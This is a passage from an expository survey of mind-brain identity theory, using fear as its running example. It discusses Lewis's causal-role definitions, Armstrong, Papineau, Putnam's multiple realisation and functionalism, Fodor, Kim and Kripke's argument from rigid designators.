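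David Rosenthal (1994) objected more generally that if we construe the properties of experiences as neither mental nor physical, "we inevitably lose the distinctively mental". The report of fear seems to support him. A creature could truthfully make the same report if danger and the urge to flee always went with an inner state that it did not feel at all. Smart replied that topic-neutral does not mean non-mental, and that a neutral description can apply to something mental, as it can to something physical. Polger strengthens the reply by denying that Smart ever meant to translate talk of sensations. On his reading, Smart's formula merely illustrates that such talk is already neutral. Then it doesn't matter that the creature could use the formula, just as it doesn't matter that "someone is in the room" is true when the visitor is a plumber. This saves Smart from a bad translation, but he still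 needs another reason to think that "I am frightened", in its ordinary sense, is as neutral as the formula, and many people will think that it plainly means more.

### Pain, distress and fear

Smart wrote about after-images rather than pain, the more obvious example, because, he explained, the word "pain" brings in the notion of distress, which was irrelevant to his purpose. Citing Ryle, he took distress to be an "agitation-condition" that we can analyse in terms of behaviour. Having an after-image does not imply distress, so it gave him a clear case of something that a person reports and that no account of her behaviour seems to capture. He still took "I have a pain" to report something beyond distress, which he identified with a brain process.

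Fear is much more like pain than like an after-image in this respect, and Ryle used "agitation" for emotional states in general. If we follow the division strictly, Smart's 1959 theory gives a behavioural account of the walker's agitation and identifies only the accompanying sensations, such as the feeling of her heart pounding, with brain processes. It therefore does not identify her fear with a brain process. The account of her agitation would then have the same trouble as Ryle's with someone who masters her terror, stands still and says nothing. The feeling of fear, as opposed to the feeling of a racing heart, would not clearly belong to either part of the theory, unless James was right that it consists only of bodily feelings.

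Feigl's version avoids this difficulty because he counted emotions among the raw feels. Smart could have done the same by treating felt fear as another experience that the walker reports. D.M. Armstrong argued from the causes and effects of mental states that the identity theory applies to all of them, not only to sensations, and Smart eventually agreed.

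## Lewis and Armstrong, 1966 to 1972: the argument from causes

Smart had chosen materialism over epiphenomenalism because it was simpler, though the two were otherwise tied. Simplicity is weak support for a claim as large as the identity of fear with a brain process, and in 1960 Richard Brandt also questioned whether the theory is any simpler than one form of dualism. The American philosopher David Lewis and the Australian philosopher D.M. Armstrong based a better argument on the causes and effects of mental states.

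Lewis published the argument from causes first, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966). He observed that most defenders of the identity theory said only that we are free to accept it, but he thought that anyone who expects physics to explain every physical event must accept it.

### The bicycle lock

Lewis's model was a combination lock on a bicycle chain. To call the lock "unlocked" is to say that it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically makes the lock open when someone pulls it gently. We can know this without knowing what is inside. Someone who takes the lock apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So in locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots aligned. This conclusion doesn't rely on the claim that one state is a simpler supposition than two, because "unlocked"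 just means whatever state has those typical causes and effects.

Lewis held that our words for experiences work in the same way. Each kind of experience is defined by its causal role, meaning its most typical causes and effects, and he took this to be true by the meanings of the words. A dualist can accept this, because the definition leaves open whether the state with that role is a neural state or, in Lewis's phrase, "pulsations of ectoplasm".

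Lewis was building on Smart's topic-neutral formula, in which a speaker compares what is going on in her with what goes on when, say, she sees an orange. He required the comparison to mention the experience's typical causes and effects, which could include other experiences, and not things that merely accompany it. The change helps with Marañón's calm adrenalin subjects, because Smart's formula gave no clear reason to deny that they were afraid. On Lewis's account, a pounding heart is an effect of fear. The subjects had some of fear's effects, but they lacked the state that typically causes both those effects and a wish to get away.

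Lewis's account also helps with hidden terror, which was a problem for Ryle. Lewis's examples were a perfect actor who pretends for life to have an experience he lacks, and a total paralytic who can never show the experiences he has. Behaviourists cannot describe these people correctly, since they hold that an experience is nothing beyond the behaviour. Lewis defined an experience by what it *typically* does, so it can occur even when something blocks its effects.

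His other premise was the hypothesis that a unified body of scientific theories, of the sort we now accept, gives a true and complete account of all physical events. This allows non-physical things to exist, provided that they never affect anything physical.

On these premises, nothing non-physical causes the walker's trembling or her step backwards, because both are physical events. Fear is by definition a state that typically causes such things, so it must be a physical state. Lewis admitted that science was far from showing that neural states fill the causal roles of experiences, but he knew of no other physical candidate.

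An epiphenomenalist might answer that a non-physical feeling perfectly correlated with N has the same effects as N. Lewis replied that a "power on" light does not make a motor run, even if it is lit whenever the current is on. He granted that such non-physical correlates may exist and that no evidence could refute them. But he argued that they would not be what we call experiences, because they do not have the effects that experiences have.

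### A toy theory of fear

In 1966 Lewis had said little about how to extract a definition of a mental state from everything people believe about it. His *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) supplied a method and introduced it with a detective story. A detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but they understand them because the detective has said what each person did. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

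Lewis proposed to treat common-sense psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about what causes mental states and what they cause, and let those platitudes define the names of the states. A very small version for fear might have four lines:

1. Danger typically causes fear.
2. Fear typically causes a racing heart.
3. Fear typically causes a wish to escape.
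4. Fear typically causes the belief that one is in danger.

Now replace the word "fear" throughout with the variable *x*, and call the result T(*x*): danger typically causes *x*, and *x* typically causes a racing heart, a wish to escape and the belief that one is in danger. The theory then defines its own term:

fear = the one state *x* such that T(*x*)

The right-hand side does not contain the word "fear" or specify whether *x* is physical. Suppose neuroscientists find that danger, acting through the eyes and ears, typically produces the brain pattern N. They trace signals from N to the nerves that speed up the heart, and show that N brings about the wish and the belief. If no other state has all these causes and effects, they have established that N = the one state *x* such that T(*x*). Since fear is that state by definition, fear = N.

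Lewis argued that the identity follows logically from a definition and a discovery. Scientists therefore don't have to posit it for the sake of simplicity after finding a correlation, as they do on the usual account.

Four lines are too few to single out fear, because recognising the bear fits them about as well. Danger causes it too, and it leads to the racing heart, the wish and the belief. Lewis held that if two candidates fit a theory equally well, its terms name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. We would have to add that a person can recognise a bear without being afraid of it, as the hunter does, and that fear can last after the bear has gone.

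The four lines also mention a wish and a belief, and Lewis's method replaces all the mental terms at once. If we write *y* for the wish and *z* for the belief, the toy theory does not distinguish them, because all we learn about either is that *x* causes it. We need more platitudes, such as that someone who wishes to escape tends to run if the way is clear, and that someone who believes she is in danger tends to say so when asked. Neuroscientists would then have to find a family of brain states connected to one another, to the senses and to behaviour in the pattern that common sense describes. No laboratory has come close to doing this for all of common-sense psychology.

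Lewis required only that most of the platitudes be true. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, we still know whom he means. Similarly, if James was right that the bodily changes come before the feeling, line 2 of the toy theory is false, but "fear" could still name the state that fits the rest. If no state came close to fitting the platitudes, there would be no such thing as fear.

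### Armstrong's extension and Place's refusal

Lewis's 1966 argument concerned experiences. Armstrong applied the same idea to the whole mind in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), which has chapters on the will, perception, mental images, bodily sensations and belief. He discussed the emotions under the will, after motives, pleasure and pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong began from the scientific view that human beings are physico-chemical mechanisms, and thought the philosopher's job was to find an account of mind that fits it. On his account, to call something a mental state is primarily to say that it is "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" in the person who has it. In some cases, it is also to say that the state is apt to result from a particular kind of stimulus. He held that what these states are in themselves is a further question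 for science, and his answer was that they are physical states of the central nervous system.

Fear is then a state apt to make a person flee, whether or not she does. The theory also covers her agitation, the feeling of her pounding heart and her awareness of being afraid. In *Introspection*, a chapter of the book, Armstrong argued that the brain scans some of its own states, much as we sense the position of our own limbs. Like any perception, this scanning can go wrong. A man may be afraid and take himself to be angry, and Armstrong expected that a sufficiently advanced science of the brain could sometimes prove such a man mistaken. He also suggested that when we feel something like pity for Lear in the theatre, knowing that there is nobody to pity, our state may stand to real pity as a mental image stands to a perception. The fear of a cinema audience might be a similar replica of real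 fear.

Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, argues that Armstrong's definition fails for beliefs because a belief has no typical behaviour. He quotes Peter Geach's example of Samuel Johnson, who, while doing penance in Uttoxeter market-place, may have stood bareheaded waiting for a shower. Nobody could have told from this that Johnson expected rain without knowing that he wanted to get wet. The objection seems right, but it is weaker against Lewis, whose platitudes relate whole combinations of mental states to behaviour. Fear suits Armstrong's formula better than belief does because frightened people generally tend to behave in a typical way, though a walker may freeze first and a soldier may hold his ground.

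Place rejected Armstrong's position, which he called a significant break. He wrote in *Collected Papers on Brain, Mind and Consciousness* (1969) that he, Feigl and Smart had differed mainly in terminology. All three had confined the identity theory to concepts that resist a behaviourist treatment and accepted behaviourism for the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Place stressed that we have no privileged access to our beliefs and desires, and he compared them to the horsepower of a car. A mechanic can find the parts that give the car its power, but the horsepower itself is a fact about what the car can do.

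Place did not deny that something in the brain explains why the walker wants to escape, but he disagreed with Lewis about dispositions. Lewis called a pure disposition "a fictitious entity" and recommended treating a supposed disposition as a real state that we pick out by its effects. On this view, the solubility of sugar is the feature of the sugar that makes it dissolve. Place thought that this feature explains the solubility but is not identical to it. So he could accept Lewis's argument about the walker's terror while refusing to apply it to her wish to run.

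### Why did her legs move?

Later philosophers found that an argument from causes does not need Lewis's claim about the meanings of words. The British philosopher David Papineau gives a clear version in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). Applied to the walker, it runs as follows:

- Her fear moves her legs.
- Every physical effect, including the movement of her legs, has a sufficient physical cause.
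- Her legs do not move twice over, from two independent causes.
- So her fear is not something separate from the physical cause.

The completeness of physics is the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Papineau states it in terms of chances, so that it holds even if some events are random. On his version, earlier physical events and physical laws alone fix how likely each physical event is. He claims that a physicist therefore never has to look outside physics to explain a movement. Other sciences are not complete in this way. A psychologist explaining a sudden pain, for example, may have to mention a drawing pin, which is not mental.

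This is an empirical claim, and people believe it because of what physiologists have found. They have traced movement back from the muscles to the motor nerves and into the brain, and have found ordinary chemistry and electricity at every step they understand. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane. Nobody has followed every step from the sight of a bear to a movement of the legs, so this long record of success supports the claim but does not prove it.

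A dualist can reject the claim and hold that the mind acts on the brain, as the neurophysiologist John Eccles did. Lewis called this view the dualism of the common man and respected it as "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation", but he expected advances in physical explanation to make it incredible. Its defenders have to hold that some neurons in the brain behave differently from the way physics predicts, and nobody has found such neurons.

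Other dualists, the epiphenomenalists, deny that felt fear has any physical effects. Papineau replies that if conscious thirst does not send us to the fridge for a beer, we must rethink most of what we believe about human action. He suspects that epiphenomenalists accept this only because they are convinced that any physical account leaves consciousness out. James held that the body reacts before the feeling arises. If he was right, felt fear does not cause the walker's first step, but it may still cause her to hurry home, avoid the path the next day, or tell a friend how frightened she was. Any one of these physical effects is enough for the argument.

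A dualist can also accept that the walker's movement has two causes, the felt fear and N. Papineau compares double causation to a man who dies because he is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment. The man would have died without the shot, whereas the walker would presumably have stayed where she was if she had not been afraid. A dualist can answer that the shot and the lightning coincide by chance, while a law of nature ties felt fear to N, so that without the fear N would be absent too and she would stay put. This is consistent, but since N is sufficient to move her legs, it is hard to see what the feeling adds. Lewis's "power on" light is also tied by law to the current, yet it does not make the machine run.

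The argument supports physicalism more clearly than it supports type identity. Papineau thinks it implausible that everyone who worries about the future shares some molecular property. He argues that we can still say, in a looser sense, that fear causes movement if a creature's physical state guarantees its fear, even when fear is not the same kind of physical state in every creature. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role regardless of what fills it, can accept this. Lewis allowed in 1972 that different states might fill the role in different species.

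### Role and feeling

Lewis's version depends on the claim that an experience is defined by its causal role, which he did not try to prove. His evidence was that the platitudes have a "strong odor of analyticity", meaning that they seem true because of what their words mean. This is convincing for "fear", since somebody who said that fear has nothing to do with danger or with wanting to get away would seem not to know what the word means.

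It is less clear that the causal role tells us what the feeling is. The detective identifies X by what he did, but firing three shots into the study is not what makes Plum the man he is. Lewis accepted the parallel point about experiences, that a state has its causal role only because of the laws of nature and could have lacked it. He thought it was for neuroscience to find out what the state is in itself. His critics think we already know something of what fear is in itself because we have felt it, and that this knowledge is not about causes. The dualist John Foster objects that functional definitions fail to do justice to conscious experience. Karl Popper, in *Recent Materialist Theories*, admired Armstrong's book but thought it minimised what Feigl had called the "internal illumination" of our world through consciousness. Even Smart, who came to accept Armstrong's view of beliefs and desires,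 remarked that the earlier identity theory perhaps deals more directly with reports of immediate experience.

Lewis replied that introspection is part of the role, since one typical effect of an experience is to make us aware of it. Armstrong compared introspection to feeling pressure on the skin, when we may know only that something is pressing and roughly how hard. In the same way, he thought, the walker is aware only that something in her is pushing her towards certain behaviour. This seems an incomplete description of terror. Terror and disgust can both push a person away from something, yet she can easily tell them apart. Armstrong could reply that they push her towards different behaviour, but that does not seem to her to be how she tells them apart.

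These objections have less force against Papineau's version, which does not define fear by its role. A critic who holds that the feeling of fear is something beyond the role still has to say whether the feeling ever makes the walker do anything. If it makes her say afterwards how horrible it was, it has a physical effect, and the argument applies to the feeling itself. Otherwise, she would have said the same words without it.

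## Putnam, Fodor and Kim, 1967 to 1992: the same state in different bodies

If the argument from causes is sound, the walker's fear is some physical state of the walker. Type identity also holds that fear is a single physical kind shared by every frightened creature. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such kinds very probably do not exist. His main example was pain, but he meant the argument to apply to hunger, thirst and anger too.

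Putnam rejected the logical objections that Place and Smart had worked to answer, and he had a good argument for preferring identity to mere correlation. If light were only correlated with electromagnetic radiation, we would have to ask what light was and why it always accompanied the radiation. If light is the radiation, neither question arises. Identifying pain with a brain state would remove the same two questions about pain, but only if there is a brain state to identify it with.

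### One state in several kinds of brain

According to Putnam, a brain-state theorist has to specify a physical-chemical state that is possible for the brain of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus, and impossible for the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain. The state must also turn up, as a matter of natural law, in any extraterrestrial that feels pain. His argument runs:

1. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in pain.
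2. If pain is identical to some physical-chemical state, then every creature in pain is in that state, and no other creature is.
3. Very probably, no physical-chemical state meets this condition.
4. So, very probably, pain is not identical to any physical-chemical state.

Putnam conceded that the third step could be wrong. Octopus and mammal eyes have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. Evolution might likewise have produced the same physical basis for pain everywhere, but he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. He offered no evidence for the first step, writing only that octopuses "certainly feel pain".

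Putnam understood brain-state theorists to hold that *every* psychological state is a brain state, so a critic needs only one exception. Suppose that a hungry dog is in brain state A but not B, and a hungry octopus is in B but not A. Hunger can't be A, because the octopus is hungry without being in A, and it can't be B, because the dog is hungry without being in B. The general theory is then false, even if every other mental state has a single physical basis. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that someone could find such a case.

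This refutes only the fully general theory, that all mental states are brain processes. Place, Feigl and, as of 1959, Smart had never held that view, and a defender could concede that hunger is not a brain process while maintaining that felt fear is. Refuting the identity theory of fear requires a case in which fear itself has two physical bases.

The argument also comes in two strengths. Multiple *realisation*, the stronger claim, means that actual creatures share a mental state but differ in its physical basis, as dogs and octopuses may do. Multiple *realisability* means only that such creatures could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the stock examples of silicon androids and Martians full of green slime. Merely possible creatures matter because the identity theorists thought that mental states were identical to physical states by natural law,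 and a law has to cover cases that never arise.

Imaginary examples are easy to invent, but they are weaker evidence. No one has ever met a frightened android, and people who find one easy to imagine usually assume that anything with the right internal organisation would be afraid, which a type identity theorist denies. Real animals are a better test, though some philosophers later questioned whether their biology supports Putnam.

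### Functionalism

Putnam wanted to replace the brain-state theory as well as refute it. His alternative became known as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever physical state fills that role. The usual comparison is with mousetraps, which can be made from a spring, a cage or a pot of glue because a mousetrap is defined by its function of catching mice.

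Putnam stated the view with the help of an abstract machine called a probabilistic automaton. Its machine table covers every combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, and gives the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output. A toy table for a small animal might look like this:

| Present state | Senses register | Next state | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | no predator | C | feeds |
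| C | predator | F | freezes |
| F | predator | F | flees |
| F | no predator | C or F, equally likely | hides |

The table doesn't specify what F consists of. In a rat it might be a pattern of nerve activity, and in a robot the position of a switch. Anything whose states are related as the table describes has this functional organisation, and it is in F whenever it is in the state that has F's role in the table.

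A simple toy could satisfy these four lines, and few people would call it afraid. So Putnam required much more of a creature that feels pain. It must have something like preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sense organs that normally signal damage. It is in pain when it receives such signals and places a high negative value on them. He added a clause so that a swarm of bees would not itself count as feeling pain. He admitted that all this was vague, but thought it no vaguer than the brain-state theory.

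Like Lewis, Putnam used paralysis against the behaviourists. Suppose a surgeon cuts the motor nerves of two animals and the pain fibres of only one. Neither can move, but the one with intact pain fibres still feels pain. Functionalists can accept this because the animals receive different signals.

Functionalism differs from Lewis's theory, although both start from causal roles. For Lewis, fear is the state that *fills* the role, so in people it may be the brain pattern N. For Putnam, being afraid is the more abstract condition of having some state or other in that role. Similarly, with Lewis's bicycle lock, we could say that being unlocked is having the slots aligned, or that it is being in whatever state lets the lock open. On the second description, locks with quite different insides can share the property of being unlocked. Functionalism in this form doesn't require physicalism because,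 as Putnam pointed out, a system made of a body and a soul could satisfy a machine table.

Putnam gave a further reason to expect different species to share functional states. We judge from animals' behaviour that they are hungry or angry. Similar behaviour is some reason to think two animals have similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to think they are alike in physical detail. He added that we would not call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to seek drink and to stop when it had drunk enough. This is a good reason to expect functional similarities among the animals we call thirsty, but a weaker reason to think that thirst *is* a functional state, because the similarities come partly from how we classify animals.

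Putnam himself had abandoned functionalism by 1988. He argued that creatures in quite different computational states could share a mental state, so it failed for much the same reason as the brain-state theory.

### Fodor: a list is not a kind

The brain-state theorist could define pain as a disjunction, a list joined by "or": the dog's state or the octopus's state or the lizard's, and so on. Putnam had dismissed this definition in a sentence as ad hoc. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, tried to explain what was wrong with it.

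His target was the view that every science must reduce to physics. In the standard model of reduction, scientists derive the laws of one science from those of another by means of "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. Applied to fear, a reduction of psychology to neurology might go:

- Law of psychology: if x is afraid, x comes to want to escape.
- Bridge law: x is afraid if and only if x is in N.
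- Bridge law: x wants to escape if and only if x is in M.
- Law of neurology: if x is in N, x comes to be in M.

The law of psychology follows from the other three statements. But if fear has many physical bases, "x is in N" has to become "x is in N₁ or N₂ or N₃…", and the list must cover every creature that could be afraid under the laws of nature.

Fodor objected that such a list is not a natural kind, by which he meant a category that figures in the laws of some science. A description can be true of many things without picking out a kind. Many objects have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, for example, but no science has a law about them. Joining two kinds with "or" does not generally produce a third. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but Fodor did not think it a law that either sunlight on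 green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat.

Fodor compared psychology with economics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, applies to monetary exchanges, whether people pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", and the shared features that interest an economist are not physical. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later gave a similar example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An American sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw and what he wants can predict that he will dial another 1. Someone who knew only about his neurons and muscles could describe each movement, but would miss the generalisation that also covers a witness who learned the number differently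 and presses the keys with another finger.

Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that a reduction needs only one-way bridge laws, such as "if a human being is in N, he is afraid", which can hold however many other bases fear has. This may defend reduction, but it does not defend type identity, which needs the bridge laws to hold in both directions.

Fodor did not claim to have proved his case. He granted that he was explaining kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and that this circle gave him "no firm footing". He also granted that there might turn out to be a physical kind for every psychological kind, though he thought this very unlikely.

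He did not give up physicalism. The row of numerals

1 1 2

contains two types of numeral and three tokens. Every token is a physical mark on a page or a screen. A child may write one 1 in chalk and the next in ink, and each is still some physical thing, although the type "1" is not a kind of chalk or a kind of ink. Fodor held the corresponding view of the events that any science describes, fear included, and called it token physicalism.

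Fodor thought that if neurologists found different brain events in different frightened animals, and could explain why all of them produced flight and vigilance, this would support token identity as well as a perfect one-to-one match between fear and a single brain state would.

### A rat, an octopus and a person

A rat smells a cat and freezes. An octopus sees a moray eel, squirts ink and jets away. The walker sees the bear, stops and backs off. The rat and the walker have broadly similar brains. Both have an amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that helps detect and react to threats. The octopus has no amygdala, its gullet runs through the middle of its brain, and most of its nerve cells are in its arms.

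The three very plausibly share one state in the sense that danger causes it and it makes the animal protect itself. If "fear" means only this, then fear has at least two physical bases and Putnam's argument succeeds. But this does little damage to an identity theory like Place's, which concerned only the *experience*.

To make the argument about felt fear, the critic must show that the octopus feels something and that the feeling is fear. Putnam judged this by behaviour, but Cannon's ether patients showed that even people can display an emotion without the feeling it normally expresses. Biologists can also test whether an animal learns from a threatening encounter or gives up food to avoid another. Positive results would make a feeling more likely, but they would still be evidence about what the state does.

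We have our best reason for crediting the rat with felt fear because its brain is so like ours, but that likeness also makes it a poor counterexample to the identity theory. The octopus would be an excellent counterexample, but its brain is so unlike ours that we have much less reason to credit it with felt fear. Putnam's argument is strong against the claim that the functional state common to all three animals is one physical kind. As an argument against the identity theory of felt fear, it depends on a premise about octopus experience that nobody in 1967 could check.

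### Lewis: identity relative to a population

In a 1969 review of the book containing Putnam's paper, Lewis argued that the identity theorist could accept Putnam's facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reply. Three statements seem inconsistent: there is only one winning lottery number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. They are consistent if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 last week. Similarly, there may be one state that is pain for each kind of nervous system, one in people and another in molluscs.

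This follows naturally from his earlier account, since being unlocked is a different arrangement of parts in a bicycle lock than in a bank vault.

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), David Lewis imagined two characters and wanted to say that both are in pain. A Martian responds to injury as we do, but his mind is hydraulic, and pinching his skin inflates small cavities in his feet. A madman has the brain state that we have when we are in pain, but his is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his thoughts to mathematics. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that neither existing theory could allow for both. An identity theorist who equates pain with our brain state has to leave out the Martian, and a functionalist has to leave out the madman, because his state does not play the causal role of pain.

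Lewis proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that *typically* fills the role in the appropriate population. The Martian is in pain because cavity inflation fills the role among Martians, and the madman is in pain because his brain state fills it among human beings, though not in him. Lewis gave four rough guides for choosing the population: it should perhaps be us, since the concept of pain is ours; it should include the creature in question; the creature should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural group such as a species.

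On Lewis's solution, whether someone is in pain depends partly on other people. If a plague killed everybody except the madman and a few others with his peculiar wiring, he would no longer be exceptional among the living. Judged against them, he would no longer be in pain, although nothing in him had changed. Lewis could count the dead as members of the species, which seems sensible, but it would still be odd to need facts about the rest of the population to establish whether a man is suffering.

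On this proposal, if fear is N in people and some quite different state in octopuses, an octopus and a person may both be afraid while sharing only a role. Lewis denied that this left out the feeling. At the end of the essay he insisted that pain is a feeling, so any theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) counted our ability to recognise pain when it recurs as part of its role. His view therefore implies that Martian pain feels painful because of what cavity inflation does among Martians. Many people will find it easier to believe that the Martian is in some bad state, and that how the state feels is a further question.

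Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç found a precedent in temperature, a favourite example of successful reduction in physics. In a gas, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. In a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, it is mean *maximal* molecular kinetic energy. In a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart, it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature because of the radiation in it. Nobody concludes for that reason that temperature is not physical, so a critic should not conclude that pain is not physical because it has several bases.

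The temperature example shows that physicalism can survive multiple realisation, but it is a weaker defence of identities restricted to one domain. Statistical mechanics defines temperature for all these systems by how a system's entropy *S* changes with its energy *E*: 1/*T* = ∂*S*/∂*E*. Temperature thus seems to be a single physical quantity at a more abstract level. An identity theorist may hope that neuroscientists will one day find something similarly general that all frightened brains share, but nobody in these debates had proposed such a quantity.

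### Kim: pain and jade

By 1992 most philosophers of mind assumed that multiple realisation had refuted type identity. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) granted that pain has many physical bases but argued that his colleagues had misunderstood what follows from this.

If pain is Nₕ in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles and Nₘ in Martians, Kim asked, why is it not the disjunction "Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ"? Fodor had called such lists wildly disjunctive, but Kim thought this labelled the problem without diagnosing it. His diagnosis began with jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If we examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned that every piece was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, because "Jade is green" is really two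 laws joined together.

A proper law is "projectible", meaning that observed cases give some reason to expect the next case to be the same. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996). Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them therefore has "arthritis or lupus". If these cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, though none of the 50,000 had been treated for lupus.

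Kim then applied this to pain. Suppose experiments have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. If this holds because of how human brains work, we have no reason to expect it to hold in Martians, whose brains work differently. Pain and the list of its physical bases go together as a matter of law, so if the list is unfit for laws, pain is too. Fodor therefore cannot reject the list and keep pain as a scientific kind.

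What remains, in Kim's view, are local reductions, with bridge laws restricted to a species or a type of structure:

- If x is human, then x is in pain if and only if x is in Nₕ.
- If x is a reptile, then x is in pain if and only if x is in Nᵣ.

Kim argued that human psychology reduces to human neurology and reptile psychology to reptile neurology, and that there is no single science of pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes him as turning the anti-reductionist argument into an argument for reduction.

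This creates a problem for identity theorists. Block had asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that functionalists could offer nothing more. But he had to choose between accepting pain as a disjunctive kind and saying that the word "pain", like "table", expresses a useful concept to which no single property corresponds. He called the choice troubling and declined to promote either option. People who think that all pains hurt will want a third answer. Kim set them aside because he thought they would reject any reduction, even if one brain state accompanied pain in every species. He was probably right about many of them, but Feigl, a type identity theorist, also believed that raw feels are real and hoped to identify them with something physical.

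Block thought that Kim had exaggerated how different the physical bases could be. Anything that thinks needs far more structure than a teacup, so the laws of nature limit the ways of building a thinker, and evolution pushes creatures towards similar solutions within those limits. If natural selection linked random pain to anxiety in us, it may have done the same in other evolved animals, so we have some reason to project the law to them after all. This seems especially plausible for fear, since nearly every animal has had to deal with predators. But this argument gives us much more reason to expect similar organisation than the same chemistry, so it supports psychology as a general science more than it supports type identity.

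### Variation within one person

Lewis and Kim both needed groups within which a mental state has a stable physical basis. Block had already argued in 1978 that these groups would have to be so narrow that psychology would lose most of its generalisations. Ronald Endicott added evidence from brain plasticity in 1993. Different neural structures can come to serve the same psychological function in one person after an injury, during development, or when the demands of a task change. Terence Horgan suggested in the same year that a single mental state might have several neural bases in one person at the same moment, but he stressed that nobody yet knew whether this was so.

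Kim had anticipated much of this. He observed that neuroscientists look for the neural basis of a mental capacity across the whole species, and that their work would make little sense if human brains differed greatly in the relevant ways. He thought that people probably vary more than Chevrolets of the same model, but no more in their psychology than in their anatomy, and nobody doubts that general knowledge of anatomy is possible. If the variation proved large, reductions would have to cover smaller groups of people, but each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurology.

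This reply is a sound defence of physicalism. How well it defends type identity depends largely on how small the groups become. Block narrowed them from human pain to "Ned-pain" and then to "Ned-pain-now". If the walker's fear is N before a stroke and some other state afterwards, we can identify her fear before the stroke with one physical kind and her fear after it with another. Patients who lack an amygdala offer one real test of how far human fear varies in this way. But if each kind covered only one episode in one person, the claim that fear is a physical kind would mean only that this episode is a physical event, which is all that Fodor's token physicalism requires.

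## Kripke and Chalmers, 1970 to 1996: whether the brain state could exist without the feeling

Putnam's octopus was supposed to have a mental state without our brain state. The opposite case, a creature that has N and feels nothing, would be just as damaging to type identity theory. In lectures at Princeton in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the theory is false if such a creature could have existed, even if none ever did. Polger points out that the two objections have the same form, since both deny that sensations and brain processes match one to one. They differ in that Putnam relied on actual animals, while Kripke relied on situations that never arose.

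In his reply to the objector who imagined turning to stone, Smart had treated the identity of sensations with brain processes as contingent, like that of lightning with an electrical discharge. Kripke (1980) argued in *Naming and Necessity*, the published version of his lectures, that neither identity could be contingent.

### Rigid designators

A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the President of the United States in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the election, and the phrase would then have picked him out. Kripke's test was to ask whether someone else might have fit the term. Someone other than Nixon might have been President in 1970, but nobody other than Nixon might have been Nixon.

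Kripke derived the necessity of identity from the assumption that everything is necessarily identical with itself and the familiar principle that identical things share all their properties.

1. *x* is necessarily identical with *x*.
2. So *x* has the property of being necessarily identical with *x*.
3. If *x* = *y*, then *y* has every property that *x* has.
4. So if *x* = *y*, then *y* is necessarily identical with *x*.

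It follows that a true identity statement with a rigid designator on each side is necessarily true. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the Evening Star and the Morning Star, and both name Venus. If both names are rigid, Hesperus could not have failed to be Phosphorus. Two descriptions, however, can fit the same person contingently. The inventor of bifocals was the first Postmaster General of the United States, since Benjamin Franklin was both, but one man might have invented bifocals while another ran the post. Kripke wrote that identifying properties can coincide contingently, but objects cannot be "contingently identical".

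This seems wrong at first, because astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and for all they knew it might have turned out otherwise. Kripke replied that "might" here only expresses ignorance. In 1970 nobody had proved that four colours are enough for every map, so for all anyone knew the answer might have been yes or no, but whichever answer was right was necessarily right. People could also have seen one body in the evening and a different one in the morning, and given them our two names. They would have had the same evidence as our astronomers, but they would have been using the names for other things, and Venus would still have been Venus.

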